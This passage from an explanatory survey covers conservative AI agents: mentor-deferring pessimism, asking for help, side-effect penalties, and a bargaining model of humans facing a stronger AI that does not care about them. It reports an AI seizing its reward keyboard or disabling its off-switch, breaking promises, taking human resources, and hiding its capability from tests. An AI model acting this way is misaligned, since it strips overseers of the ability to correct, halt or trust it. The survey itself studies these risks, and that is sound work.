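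Suppose the agent has three models, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Acting on its own yields 0.9, 0.8 and 0 respectively, and deferring to the mentor yields 0.5 in all three. An agent that maximizes expected value acts on its own, because 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.78, which is more than 0.5. If β is 0.95, the list must include all three models, because the first two have a combined probability of only 0.9. The worst case is then 0, so the agent defers. If β is 0.85, the first two models are enough and the worst case is 0.8, so the agent acts on its own and accepts a 10% risk of getting nothing.

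If the probabilities are right, the agent gets 0.28 less on average by deferring to the mentor. Deferring is meant to avoid the 0 it would get under the third model, but it doesn't help if the mentor would also get 0 there.

The rule is much less strict when the worst case is merely bad. If acting yielded 0.1 in the third model, the mentor's advantage would be 0.4. If the margin were drawn uniformly between 0 and 2, as in an example from Cohen and Hutter, the agent would defer to the mentor only 20% of the time.

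Evidence can remove a model from the list. If every observation is twice as likely under the first two models as under the third, two observations cut the third model's probability to 2.7%, and the agent with β at 0.95 starts to act. With β at 0.999, it needs seven observations. But the third model may differ from the others only in what it predicts will follow an action the mentor never takes. Watching the mentor then provides no evidence against that model, and the agent keeps deferring.

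### What the agent earns and what it avoids

Cohen and Hutter assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that the rewards the agent receives never fall below some positive number. They also assume that the true world and the mentor's true policy are among the countably many models the agent considers. With probability 1, the agent's value then eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, and its probability of deferring approaches zero.

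Both values count only future rewards from the agent's current position. If the agent has already done something irreversible, the mentor's prospects are equally ruined, and the guarantee still holds. Protection against irreversible harm therefore has to come from another theorem, about unprecedented events. For an event *E* that has never happened, the probability that the agent ever causes it for the first time by its own action is at most

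(1 − β) / *w*

where *w* is the prior probability of one particular model. In this "doom model", the world behaves exactly like the true one until *E* happens, and every reward after that is zero.

As long as *E* has not happened, the true model and the doom model make identical predictions, so the ratio of their probabilities stays constant. The true model's probability has at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever dropping to a hundredth of its starting value. If β is close enough to 1, the doom model therefore probably stays on the list forever. Any plan that starts by causing *E* has a worst case of zero, so the agent picks another plan, or defers if every plan has that worst case.

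For the doom model to be in the set, the set must contain every world model within some limit on computing time and memory, and a program within a related limit must be able to recognize *E*. The designers only have to choose a limit high enough to cover the true world and the disasters they worry about; nobody has to write the program that recognizes *E*.

The required pessimism can be extreme. Suppose that, after a long period in which the mentor made every decision, the true model has a probability of 0.5, and that the doom model takes 30 more bits to describe, each of which halves its probability. Then *w* is about 5 in 10 billion. To keep the chance of the disaster below 1%, 1 − β must be below about 5 in a trillion, so a β of 0.95 guarantees nothing. If the disaster would take true welfare from the top of its range to the bottom, a 1% chance of it means an expected loss of at most 1%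 of the range.

This limit holds even if the agent's reward is a poor proxy for welfare, because it applies to an event rather than to the reward. The guarantee that the agent will match the mentor covers only reward, and an agent might get more of that by, for example, seizing the keyboard its operators use to enter it. Cohen and Hutter argue informally that a pessimistic agent would avoid this if its list also included a model in which reward depends on the operators' satisfaction, but they do not consider the matter settled.

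### Precedents and gradual harm

The protection ends once an event has a precedent. If the mentor causes it even once and rewards continue, the agent can rule out the doom model. The theorem also applies equally to good and bad events, so an agent pessimistic enough to avoid an unknown disaster also avoids unprecedented benefits that are equally easy to describe.

A coin example from Cohen and Hutter shows another gap in the guarantee. The mentor chooses heads or tails by tossing a fair coin, and the reward is 1 for heads and 0.5 for tails. At every β, the agent chooses heads more than half the time in the long run. An observer judging whether the choices come from a fair coin or a slightly biased one will therefore eventually become 99% certain of the bias, which would seldom happen if the mentor made every choice. Yet with β close to 1, the agent almost certainly does not make the choice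 that raises the observer's certainty above 99%. The mentor must usually make it, after the agent's earlier choices have brought the observer close to that threshold. The guarantee could fail to prevent gradually accumulating harm in the same way.

### Whether a safe level of pessimism leaves a useful agent

In an online post also titled *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen concedes that a more pessimistic agent needs more observations before it starts to act and is less likely to outperform a human. He adds that it is unclear how useful the agent would be at a safe level of pessimism.

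The paper's case that the agent would be useful depends on how often people miss patterns that are 99% likely to be real given what they have seen. Cohen and Hutter hesitantly answer "very often", so they expect a 99% pessimistic agent with human mentors to outperform them. But in the example above, the safety theorem requires far more than 99% pessimism, and patterns that are certain to within a few parts in a trillion are much rarer.

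The set must also include the true world. If the agent in the three-model example had never considered the third model, its worst case would be at least 0.8 at every β, and it would act with full confidence. Cohen and Hutter avoid this by allowing a set that includes every world a computer could simulate, but working with such a set is intractable. They offer the design as a basis for approximations and prove nothing about how soon the agent becomes competent. In a later doctoral thesis, Cohen (2023) developed a faster-scaling statistical method that estimates the uncertainty of each prediction, and argued that pessimism based on well-measured uncertainty is a viable way to make agents safe.

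### How many questions a learner has to ask

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) prove limits, with explicit rates, on how far an agent's probability of avoiding catastrophe falls below its mentor's. Catastrophe means any irreparable harm. In each round, the agent sees an input and either acts or asks the mentor, who reveals the action he would take. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the product of these probabilities over all rounds is the overall probability of avoiding it. They call the difference between the mentor's overall probability and the agent's regret, but it is a loss below baseline in the sense used here, because the comparison is with the mentor.

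Learning theory usually requires only that the average error per round approach zero. An agent that errs in 100 of 10,000 rounds does well by that standard. But if each error carries a 5% risk of catastrophe, the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe in all 10,000 rounds is 0.6%.

Their negative result is that the worst-case loss approaches 1 if the share of rounds in which the agent asks the mentor a question approaches zero. In that worst case, the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, while the mentor is perfectly safe. The proof divides the possible inputs into many sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other is slightly risky, and asking about one section reveals nothing about the others.

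Suppose there are a million rounds, 10,000 sections and 1,000 questions. At least 9,000 sections never receive a question, so the agent has to guess in them and is wrong in about 45% of all rounds. If the risk in the proof is given its simplest value, each wrong action has at most a 1 in 20,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, and a 1 in 40,000 chance on average. Over 450,000 wrong actions, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000.

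The positive result requires the mentor's policy to belong to a known class that is simple enough for ordinary online learning. For some classes, the inputs also must not concentrate too heavily on particular points. The result also requires local generalization, which means that copying what the mentor would do in a similar situation adds a risk of at most a constant times the distance between the two situations.

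The algorithm queries the mentor at random moments to learn which policies in the class match the mentor's answers, which keeps mistakes rare. It also queries the mentor whenever the mentor has never chosen the proposed action in a similar enough situation, and this limits the risk from each mistake. Over a million rounds, with inputs described by a single number, the algorithm makes about 100 mistakes. Each adds a risk of about 1 in 10,000, for a total of about 1%.

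These figures and those in the table leave out constants and logarithmic factors. The table shows how the guarantee weakens as inputs take more numbers to describe.

| Numbers describing an input | Questions in a million rounds | Loss below the mentor | Rounds until only 10% involve a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 0.01 | 1 million |
| 2 | 250,000 | 0.06 | 10 billion |
| 10 | 720,000 | 0.52 | 10⁴² |

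A real algorithm might need fewer questions than the guarantee allows, but the guarantee as it stands is of little practical use for an agent whose inputs are images or documents.

The agent in this model never sees how risky its actions were, and it has no proxy to optimize. All it knows about safety comes from the mentor's answers. This removes the problem of a mismatched objective, but it makes safety depend on the mentor's competence. If the mentor would avoid catastrophe with a probability of 60% and the agent with 59%, the agent's loss relative to the mentor is only 0.01, yet it still has a 41% chance of catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid applications where no mentor is almost always safe.

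Some condition like local generalization is also necessary. Without it, every departure from the mentor's action could be fatal, so the agent would have to avoid all mistakes. Plaut and colleagues prove that avoiding all mistakes is impossible even for some easily learned classes.

Other results on asking for help rely on different conditions. According to Cohen and Hutter, Vanessa Kosoy proved a regret bound in 2019 for an agent with an expert mentor and a finite set of models that includes the true one. Plaut and colleagues consider a finite set unrealistic for many applications. They describe a 2019 algorithm by Maillard and colleagues that needs no Bayesian models and asks for trial runs from its current state. In the worst case, its regret and number of trial runs both grow in proportion to time.

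Like Cohen and Hutter's value guarantee, Plaut and colleagues' model compares the agent with a mentor facing the same situation, even if the agent steered itself into danger. Plaut and colleagues leave open whether an agent can match its mentor over one long, irreversible course of events while asking for help ever more rarely.

### A penalty on changing what is attainable

A mentor is not always available. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedy of holding unmentioned attributes fixed needs no mentor, but someone has to know which attributes to fix. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, propose a penalty that works without such a list, called attainable utility preservation. The designer gives the agent some auxiliary goals, which can be random. The agent earns its ordinary reward minus a penalty for changing how well it could pursue those goals:

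penalty = λ × Σ |*Q*ᵢ(action) − *Q*ᵢ(nothing)| / Σ *Q*ᵢ(nothing)

Here *Q*ᵢ is the most the agent could earn on auxiliary goal *i* after taking the action or after doing nothing for one step, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose a factory robot could earn 10 and 6 on two auxiliary goals if it did nothing. Driving through some equipment would reduce those values to 4 and 5, a total change of 7. With λ at 0.67, the penalty is 0.67 × 7/16, or about 0.29. A detour that changes the values to 9.8 and 6.1 has a penalty of about 0.01. The robot takes the detour unless its reward for doing so is more than about 0.28 lower than for driving through the equipment.

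Turner and colleagues tested the idea in five small grid worlds. The agent had to do its task without pushing a crate irreversibly into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on a conveyor belt that would destroy it, or blocking a pallet on its way to a person. They compared agents using several versions of the penalty with an agent that had no penalty and one that used relative reachability, an earlier method that penalizes making states harder to reach.

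| Agent | Tests failed |
|---|---|
| Attainable utility preservation, full version | none |
| Without a model for looking ahead | off-switch |
| Compares with the starting state | off-switch, pallet |
| Compares with a world in which it never acted | vase |
| Penalizes only decreases | off-switch |
| Relative reachability | off-switch, vase |
| No penalty | crate, person, off-switch |

The failures show how much the choice of baseline matters. An agent that compares the present with a world in which it never acted, where the vase broke, is penalized for as long as the vase stays intact, so it collects its reward and then lets the vase break. Disabling the off-switch improves the agent's prospects on nearly every goal, so penalizing only decreases in those prospects doesn't prevent it.

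Five random auxiliary goals were enough for good behaviour, which suggests that an action that makes one goal harder to achieve often makes many others harder too. But with λ above 1, the penalty was so strong that the agent never finished its task, because reaching the goal ended the episode and with it any chance of achieving the auxiliary goals.

In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) applied the method to SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states in which cell patterns grow and die. They replaced the random set of auxiliary goals with a single goal derived from random exploration. They measured side effects by the damage to green cell patterns that the agent's reward ignored, and compared the results with those of PPO, a standard training algorithm, run without a penalty.

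| Task | Side effects, relative to PPO | Reward, relative to PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Building patterns, easy version | 28% | higher |
| Building patterns, more green cells | 63% | lower |
| Building patterns, new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |
| Removing patterns | about 75% | similar |

Agents trained with a simpler penalty on every change from the starting state caused fewer side effects in the second and fourth tasks but earned less reward. In the third task, where the world also changes on its own, they usually earned none. When Turner and colleagues raised the final λ from 0.1 to 0.5 in the easy task, the agent became more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving. The penalty applies only to what the agent has learned, so the agent can still make serious mistakes during training.

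### Why preserving auxiliary goals does not limit welfare loss

The theorems in *Conservative Agency* establish that learning with the penalty converges and that rescaling the rewards has predictable effects, but they do not put a bound on the loss of true welfare. In his thesis, Turner calls it a "hope" that an agent able to pursue random goals will also remain able to pursue the right one.

That hope can fail even when the auxiliary goals include everything people value. Suppose welfare is happiness plus beauty, and the auxiliary goals are happiness alone and beauty alone. The agent starts out able to provide one unit of each, but an irreversible action would leave it able to provide only one or the other. Each auxiliary goal would still have an attainable value of 1, so the penalty would be zero, but the highest attainable welfare would fall from 2 to 1. An additional auxiliary goal that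 rewarded having both would make the penalty positive, but the designer would have to think of it or a random draw would have to include it.

The agent also weighs the penalty against the reward. In the factory example, the robot would destroy the equipment if doing so earned an extra 0.3 in reward, however much people cared about the equipment. Even perfect preservation protects only what the agent could achieve if someone gave it the right goal. Until then, the agent keeps pursuing the proxy, and regret can remain large. The method therefore depends on designers noticing the mistake and correcting the objective, which Turner and colleagues assume they will do.

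The stricter requirement that the agent keep the starting state reachable does limit how far attainable true value can fall, as Turner and colleagues prove in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*. For example, if the agent can always return to the start within 10 steps, true rewards are never negative and the discount factor is 0.99, then at least 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, of the value attainable at the start remains attainable. But many processes are irreversible, so the agent often cannot meet this requirement.

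## Bargaining with a stronger AI that does not care about humans

Mentors and side-effect penalties protect people only if developers can build them into the agent. An AI that already pursues a goal of its own, and that nobody can correct, might still treat people well if it needs something from them. How well it treats them depends on their leverage, which is what they can withhold from the AI or make it lose. Mohseni (2026) uses the economic theory of bargaining to study this case in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*.

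### What a bargain guarantees

Two people can often gain by cooperating but disagree about how to split the gain. The disagreement point is what each of them gets if they fail to agree. *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) argues that rational bargainers choose the agreement that maximizes the product of their gains over the disagreement point.

Nash derived the rule from four conditions. No other feasible agreement is better for both people than the one they choose. If the situation is symmetric, they gain equally. If they would choose an agreement from a large set, they also choose it from any part of that set that still contains it. The result doesn't depend on the units used to measure each person's utility.

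The proof rescales both utilities so that the agreement with the largest product of gains gives each person a gain of 1. Every feasible agreement then has a total gain of at most 2, because otherwise some lottery between it and the first agreement would have a product above 1. The feasible set therefore fits inside a symmetric set in which total gains are also at most 2. In that larger set, the first two conditions require a gain of 1 for each person, and the third requires the same choice in the original set.

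In Nash's example, Bill and Jack barter without money. Bill gives a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, worth 8 to him, for a pen, a toy and a knife, worth 20 to him. To Jack, the things he gives up are worth 4 and the things he receives are worth 9. Bill therefore gains 12 and Jack gains 5, and the product of their gains is 60. If Bill also handed over his box, he would gain 8 and Jack would gain 6, and the product would be 48.

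In Nash's original bargaining model, neither party can end up worse off than before they met, because Nash assumed that neither can affect the other without the other's consent. The disagreement point, which is the outcome if they fail to agree, is therefore what each party already had. Nash extended the theory in *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953) to situations in which the parties can threaten each other. *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994) describes the two stages of the extended model. Both parties first commit to what they will do if they cannot agree, and then they bargain with the results of those threats as the disagreement point.

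Suppose A and B can each earn 4 alone or 10 together. Without threats, each gets 4 plus half of the additional 2, or 5. Now suppose A commits to ruining B's business if they fail to agree, which would cost B all 4 and A 1. The disagreement point becomes 3 for A and 0 for B. They split the remaining 7 equally, so A gets 6.5 and B gets 3.5. B accepts less than he could earn alone because refusing would now leave him with nothing. Since they agree, A doesn't carry out the threat, and together they still earn the full 10.

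The threat works only if B believes it. If B refused, A would lose 1 by carrying it out, so A would rather not. Nash therefore assumed that something compels A to act on the threat, since otherwise "it will have little meaning" (quoted by Kuhn and colleagues). According to *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats* (Abreu and Pearce, 2015), compulsion matters less when the parties deal with each other repeatedly.

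### Humans and AI as bargainers

Many people hope that humans and AI will continue to need each other, so that both keep benefiting from the relationship. Mohseni calls this mutualism, a term from biology, and asks whether it can last if the AI does not care about humans.

In the model, humanity is one party and all AI systems together are the other. The model requires that the two can want different things, that each can affect the other, and that how they divide resources depends on what would happen if they stopped cooperating. It doesn't require explicit negotiations or any claim about what goes on inside an AI.

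The two parties divide one unit of resources. The following table lists the quantities in the model, with values for a running example.

| Quantity | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Human share, *x* | The part of all resources that humans get | The bargain decides |
| Human productivity, *s* | How much humans get out of their resources (1 before AI) | 10 |
| Working share | The smallest human share that keeps human labour and institutions going | 0.05 |
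| Independence, θ | What the AI can produce without humans, as a fraction of what it can produce with them | Varies |
| Bargaining power, *p* | The AI's advantage from patience, speed and the like, from 0 to 1 | Varies |
| Human cost of conflict, δ | The fraction of their pre-AI payoff that humans lose if bargaining fails | 0.5 |
| AI cost of conflict, γ | The fraction of its full output that the AI loses if bargaining fails | 0 at first |

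The human payoff is 1 − e^(−*sx*). Before AI, humans had all the resources and a productivity of 1, which gives a baseline payoff of 0.63. With a productivity of 10, they need only a 0.1 share of the resources to be as well off as before, because 10 × 0.1 = 1.

The AI's only objective is its own output, which equals its capability times its share of the resources. If humans get less than the working share, they stop contributing, and the AI's output falls to a fraction θ of what it would otherwise be.

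### Dependence must exceed the share humans need

Suppose the AI can produce 80% as much without humans as with them, so θ is 0.8. With all the resources and no human help, its output is 0.8 times its capability. With human help and a human share of *x*, its output is (1 − *x*) times its capability. The AI does better by cooperating if *x* is below 0.2, and humans are better off than before AI if *x* is above 0.1, so any share between 0.1 and 0.2 benefits both.

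If θ is 0.95, the AI will give up at most 0.05. Humans would get a payoff of 0.39 from that share, so no agreement can benefit both sides.

Mohseni proves the general rule that a share benefiting both sides exists exactly when the AI's dependence, 1 − θ, exceeds both the share humans need and the working share. Capability does not appear in this condition because it multiplies the AI's output with humans and its output without them by the same factor. An AI a million times as capable as another will give up the same share if it is equally dependent. Greater capability harms humans here only if it also makes the AI more independent, which Mohseni assumes but does not prove.

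### What the AI's bargaining power does

The two sides may not reach an agreement that benefits both, even if one is possible. To predict the agreement, Mohseni maximizes a version of Nash's product in which the human gain is raised to the power 1 − *p* and the AI's gain to the power *p*. Nash's conditions do not strictly justify this rule here, because the AI's output jumps at the working share, but the condition on dependence doesn't rely on this rule. With θ at 0.8, the running example gives these results.

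| AI's bargaining power | Human share | Human payoff | Change from before AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.82 | +29% |
| 0.5 | 0.105 | 0.65 | +3% |
| 0.9 | 0.053 | 0.41 | −35% |
| Approaching 1 | 0.05 | 0.39 | −38% |

An AI with nearly all the bargaining power gives humans only the working share, which keeps them contributing, or their disagreement payoff if that is larger, since they would refuse anything less. In the example, the working share gives humans a payoff of 0.39, and their disagreement payoff is 0.32, half of the 0.63 they had before AI. The human payoff therefore tends to 0.39. Both sides prefer this agreement to conflict, but it leaves humans about 38% worse off than they were before AI.

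Mohseni also solved the model for 16,384 combinations of parameters. In 62.3% of them, dependence was high enough for some share to benefit both sides, but the bargain left both better off in only 36.8%. These percentages depend on the parameter ranges he chose, and he warns against reading them as probabilities.

### The cost of conflict caps the loss

Humans never accept an agreement worse than disagreement, so they lose at most a fraction δ of their pre-AI payoff. The next table gives their payoff when the AI has nearly all the bargaining power.

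| Human cost of conflict | Payoff if θ is 0.8 | Payoff if θ is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.51 (loss of 20%) | 0.51 (loss of 20%) |
| 0.5 | 0.39 (loss of 38%) | 0.32 (loss of 50%) |
| 0.95 | 0.39 (loss of 38%) | 0.03 (loss of 95%) |
| 1 | 0.39 (loss of 38%) | 0 (loss of 100%) |

While the AI depends on humans, the working share also protects them, so they lose at most 38% in bargaining, even in the worst conflict. Once the AI is fully independent, every unit of resources it leaves to humans reduces its output, so no agreement is better for it than disagreement, and humans get their disagreement payoff.

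The cap therefore protects people only if δ is small, but δ is an input to the model and can be as high as 1, at which point humans have nothing. Mohseni assumes that δ rises with the AI's capability, from 0.2 to 0.95 in his illustration. How much humans would lose if cooperation ended depends on weapons, land, energy and food supplies, and bargaining theory does not determine it.

### Costs that humans can impose

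Humans have a second source of leverage if they can damage the AI when bargaining fails. This worsens the AI's disagreement point, so it will give up more to reach a deal. The AI will now accept a deal if the share humans need is smaller than its dependence plus its cost of conflict, 1 − θ + γ. With θ at 0.95 and γ at 0.08, the sum is 0.13, so the AI would leave humans the 0.1 they need, though neither source of leverage would be enough alone.

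A fully independent AI leaves humans above their baseline only if the humans can destroy more than a tenth of its output. If it produces 100 units and humans can destroy 20, it would give up a share of up to 0.2 to avoid conflict. If its output grows to 1,000 units and humans can still destroy only 20, it would give up at most 0.02. Humans would refuse that share because it is worth 0.18 to them, while disagreement is worth 0.32.

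This leverage fades only if the damage humans can do grows more slowly than the AI's output. Leverage from sabotaging a few data centres probably would fade. Leverage from a working off-switch for all of them would not, because the switch would stop the same fraction of output however large the output became. But the AI would gain a great deal by disabling such a switch. The threat also faces the difficulty Nash identified, because it works only if the AI believes humans would shut everything down even though they would lose whatever they get from the AI.

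A credible threat makes a better agreement possible but does not guarantee one. An AI with nearly all the bargaining power still concedes no more than it has to. Mohseni also points out that a relationship based only on threats is not mutualism, since the AI would do better without humans.

### Competition among suppliers

The analysis so far assumes that humanity bargains as one party, which overstates its bargaining power. Suppose the AI needs chips and two identical countries can each supply all of them. Each had a payoff of 0.63 before AI and gets 0.32 if it makes no deal. If one asks for 0.60, the other can get the deal by asking for 0.59. They keep undercutting each other until they ask for only 0.32, so both end up with their disagreement payoff, however badly the AI needs chips. If one country would get 0.32 without a deal and the other 0.40, the country that makes the deal gets at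 most 0.40.

Dependence therefore helps people only if the AI cannot get the same thing from somebody else. The two countries could ensure this by selling jointly, for example. Control of chips and data centres, which some researchers propose as a way to govern AI, gives leverage only to whoever holds it. In Mohseni's computed example, 5% of the population controls the computing supply. This group stays above its pre-AI level until θ exceeds 0.92, while everyone else is already below theirs at 0.5. The gap comes from his assumption that everyone else has less bargaining power and more to lose from conflict. When he gave them the small group's parameter values, they too stayed above their pre-AI level at 0.5.

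Competition can also help humans. If two or more AIs bid for human cooperation and only one can have it, they raise the human share to the full value of that cooperation, 1 − θ. At a θ of 0.8, humans get 0.2 of the resources and a payoff of 0.86. At 0.95, they get 0.05 and a payoff of 0.39. The value of cooperation falls to zero as the AIs stop needing human help. Copies of one model, or several models run by one developer, might also bargain as a single party instead of bidding against each other.

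### Promises from an AI whose power is growing

Humans may have leverage now and expect to lose it. When one side is growing stronger, the other has little reason to trust the stronger side's promise to honour the current agreement later. Theorists of war have long treated this as a reason for the weakening side to act early. Mohseni models this problem with two periods. After the first, humans can halt the development of a more capable and independent AI, in which case both sides keep what they have. Otherwise, the two sides bargain again under the new conditions.

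One of his examples starts with an AI that has a capability of 2, a θ of 0.2 and little bargaining power. Human productivity is 3, and humans would lose 20% in a conflict. The first bargain gives humans a payoff of about 0.84 and the AI an output of about 0.76. In the second period, the AI's capability is 100, human productivity is 10, and humans would lose 80% in a conflict. If the AI has also become fully independent, humans end up with 0.13.

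If humans foresee this, they halt the transition. Both sides would do better if humans had a share of 0.2 in the second period. Their payoff would be 0.86, and the AI's output would be 80, more than a hundred times what it gets after a halt. The AI would promise that share beforehand, but unless something binds it, it would do better to break the promise afterwards, so humans have no reason to believe it.

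Mohseni tried a range of second-period conditions, and an AI that does not care about humans faced a wasteful halt of this kind in 65% of cases. He proves that wasteful halts no longer occur if the AI can bind itself to a later share. But the commitment device has to bind an AI that may one day outthink whoever enforces it, and the device's terms are themselves the result of a bargain. Mohseni therefore argues for building such devices while humans can still halt the transition.

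Halting at the right time also requires knowing how capable the AI is. Suppose that humans halt any AI they know to be highly capable, that continuing is worth 100 to such an AI, and that tests catch 60% of attempts to hide capability. Hiding then gives the AI a 40% chance of continuing, so it benefits from hiding if doing so lowers its payoff by less than 40. In the equilibria Mohseni studies, all highly capable AIs hide their capability if such AIs are not too common. Even those that care about humans hide, because they also lose by being halted. Catching a highly capable AI underperforming on a test is therefore no evidence about its intentions.

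### Comparative advantage and growth

Economists have a well-known reason to think that people will stay useful even if an AI does everything better than they do. The total amount of AI is limited, so it can be worthwhile to leave some tasks to humans and use the AI where its lead is greatest. Mohseni attributes the argument to the economics writer Noah Smith, who recognizes an exception: if energy can be turned into computing power, it could be worthwhile to starve humans to make more AI.

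In the model, comparative advantage means only that θ is below 1, which is a weaker condition than humans need. If human work adds 3% to what the AI can produce, θ is 0.97 and the AI will give up at most 0.03 of the resources for it. Humans in the running example need 0.1, and even keeping them at work takes 0.05, so the AI does without them. Mohseni compares this to what happened to horses. The United States lost most of its horses and mules after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them.

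Growth strengthens the argument, because as human productivity rises, people need a smaller share to live as well as before. With a productivity of 30 instead of 10, the working share of 0.05 alone gives humans a payoff of 0.78, 23% more than before AI. Even an AI with all the bargaining power would then leave them better off, as long as θ stayed below 0.95. The outcome depends on whether the share humans need shrinks faster than the AI's dependence does.

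Mohseni's main illustration may overstate how badly this race goes for humans. It holds human productivity at 3 while the AI's capability grows a thousandfold, so humans need a third of all resources throughout. Exchange stops making them better off about a quarter of the way along this path. In response to the argument from growth, Mohseni says that people need land, food and energy, and that technology can reduce the amounts only up to a point. He also accepts that dependence might never end if new tasks for humans keep appearing. But once θ reaches 1, growth alone does not help, because even if humans need very few resources, an AI that doesn't care about them has no reason to provide any.

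### Legal rights for AIs

The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose giving AIs the right to make contracts and own property. As Mohseni describes their argument, these rights would make repeated trade possible, and either side would then lose future trade if it attacked or cheated the other. This would give humans leverage over the AI.

This leverage is limited by how much the AI gains from trade. At a θ of 0.8, an AI that stops cooperating loses up to a fifth of its output. At 0.99 it loses at most a hundredth, and it may gain more by seizing what humans own. Salib and Goldstein set aside the most capable AIs, which "may simply not need anything from humans", so their proposal and Mohseni's result mostly concern different stages of AI capability. Legal rights for AIs may help keep the peace while AIs still depend on people, but they don't settle what happens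 afterwards.

The economist Robin Hanson places more weight on law. He argues that if all parties accept the same law, humans can live on income from what they own, even when nobody needs their work. Mohseni answers that somebody has to enforce the law. Once humans have no leverage, the enforcer is either another AI, whose attitude to humans then matters, or a constraint inside the AI, which is a form of alignment.

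This reply is less conclusive if there are many AIs. They might need property law to deal with each other, and taking everything from humans might make their own property less secure. Their loss from breaking the law would then grow with their economy, so γ would not shrink as they became more capable. Mohseni's model of leverage cannot represent this, because it treats all the AIs as one party. The protection would fail if the AIs could exclude humans from the law without weakening it for themselves.

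Some people expect AI to remain a tool without goals of its own. In that case, the other party in the bargain is whoever controls the AI, and the same results apply to everyone else's leverage over that person or group.

### War and peace

Much of the earlier work on bargaining between humans and AI is about whether they will fight. War wastes resources, so two rational parties should usually find an agreement that both prefer to war. According to Mohseni, Goldstein argues that the common obstacles to agreement, hidden information and promises that nobody can trust, are unusually likely between humans and AI.

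Mohseni's model assumes that the two sides find an agreement whenever one exists, so it leaves out these failures. But it shows that humans may gain little from avoiding them. In the running example, when the AI is dependent and has nearly all the bargaining power, humans get 0.39 from peace and 0.32 from conflict. If humans would lose only 20% in a conflict, the AI keeps nearly all the benefit of peace by offering them almost exactly what they would have after a conflict.

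### An AI that leaves humans alone

An AI that no longer needs people might ignore them. Matthew Barnett has argued that it would also have less reason to harm them. If it can get what it wants without taking anything from humans, they lose nothing when bargaining fails, so δ is zero and they stay at 0.63.

Mohseni accepts this and separates two claims. An AI that neither needs humans nor cares about them ends mutualism, whatever δ is. Humans also end up worse off than before AI only if δ is above zero. For this to happen, the AI only has to want more resources, including the ones humans have. In the ordinary course of pursuing its goal, it outbids people for land, energy and materials, which leaves them with less. This takes no war or threat, so the AI doesn't have to make a threat believable.

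How much people would lose also depends on what they keep besides resources. Suppose they were left with 30% of the world's resources. With pre-AI productivity, their payoff would be 0.26, a loss of 59%. If they kept a productivity of 10, their payoff would be 0.95, well above the baseline, and the AI could take up to 90% of all resources without leaving them worse off than before. This second case would require people to be able to keep using the better technology without the AI's help. Mohseni rules it out by setting the disagreement payoff at or below the pre-AI level.

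## How much an AI must care about humans to leave them an adequate share

Once an AI needs nothing from people and they cannot damage it, they have no leverage. Any share they get beyond what they could hold on to without an agreement then depends on what the AI wants. To study this case, Mohseni adds a second motive to the bargaining model, so that the AI's payoff becomes

(1 − α) × its own output + α × the human payoff

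The degree of care, α, ranges from 0 for an AI that values only its own goal to 1 for an AI that values only the human payoff. Care describes what the AI reliably does with resources, not its feelings. In the running example, human productivity is 10, so humans need a 0.1 share of all resources to regain their pre-AI payoff of 0.63.

### The required degree of care

Let *k* be the AI's capability, meaning its output per unit of resources, and let *m* be the marginal human payoff per unit of resources. The AI weights its own output by 1 − α and human payoff by α. When it hands over a small amount of resources, it loses *k* per unit and humans gain *m* per unit, so giving more raises its weighted total as long as α*m* exceeds (1 − α)*k*. Human payoff has diminishing returns, so *m* falls from 10 when humans have nothing to 3.68 when their share is 0.1.

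An AI with nearly all the bargaining power chooses the share it likes best among those humans would accept. It leaves them above their pre-AI level only if it still wants to give more when they have 0.1, which requires

α > *k* / (*k* + *m*), with *m* = 3.68

An AI with less bargaining power may have to concede more than it would like, but it still refuses any deal that is worse for it than keeping everything. Giving humans a share of 0.1 reduces the AI's output by 0.1*k* and produces a human payoff of 0.63, so the AI accepts only if α × 0.63 is at least (1 − α) × 0.1*k*. A larger share requires at least as much care, because the human payoff per unit of resources falls as the share grows. The AI's care for humans, α, must therefore be at least 0.1*k* / (0.1*k* + 0.63), however the two sides bargain.

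| AI capability *k* | Lower bound for any bargain | Required care if the AI has all the bargaining power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| 1,000 | 0.994 | 0.996 |

An AI that cares about humans, but less than the required level, may give them nothing. At a capability of 100, an AI with a care of 0.9 values giving humans the first unit of resources at 0.9 × 10 = 9 and keeping it at 0.1 × 100 = 10, so it keeps everything. With a care of 0.95, it gives humans a share of 0.064, and their payoff is 0.47. With a care of 0.99, it gives them 0.23, and their payoff is 0.90.

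An AI that still partly depends on people can need less care than this. Mohseni proves that the required care never falls as the AI becomes more independent, gains bargaining power, or can inflict greater losses on humans in a conflict. In his example of a small group that controls the computing supply, the care required for everyone else to get an adequate share is 0.81 if the AI could produce half as much without humans as with them, and 0.96 if it could produce 90% as much.

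People may also demand more than their pre-AI level. In the two-period example, where they can halt the development of a stronger AI, they compare the later deal with the one they already have. An AI with a care of 0.8 gives them everything in the first period, for a payoff of 0.95. To match that payoff in the second period, they need a share of 0.3. At that share *m* is only 0.50, so the required care is 0.995. Moderate care can therefore make wasteful halts more common. They occur under 65% of the second-period conditions if the AI has no care, 86% if its care is 0.8, 43% if it is 0.99, and none if it is 0.998 or higher.

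### Units and insatiable goals

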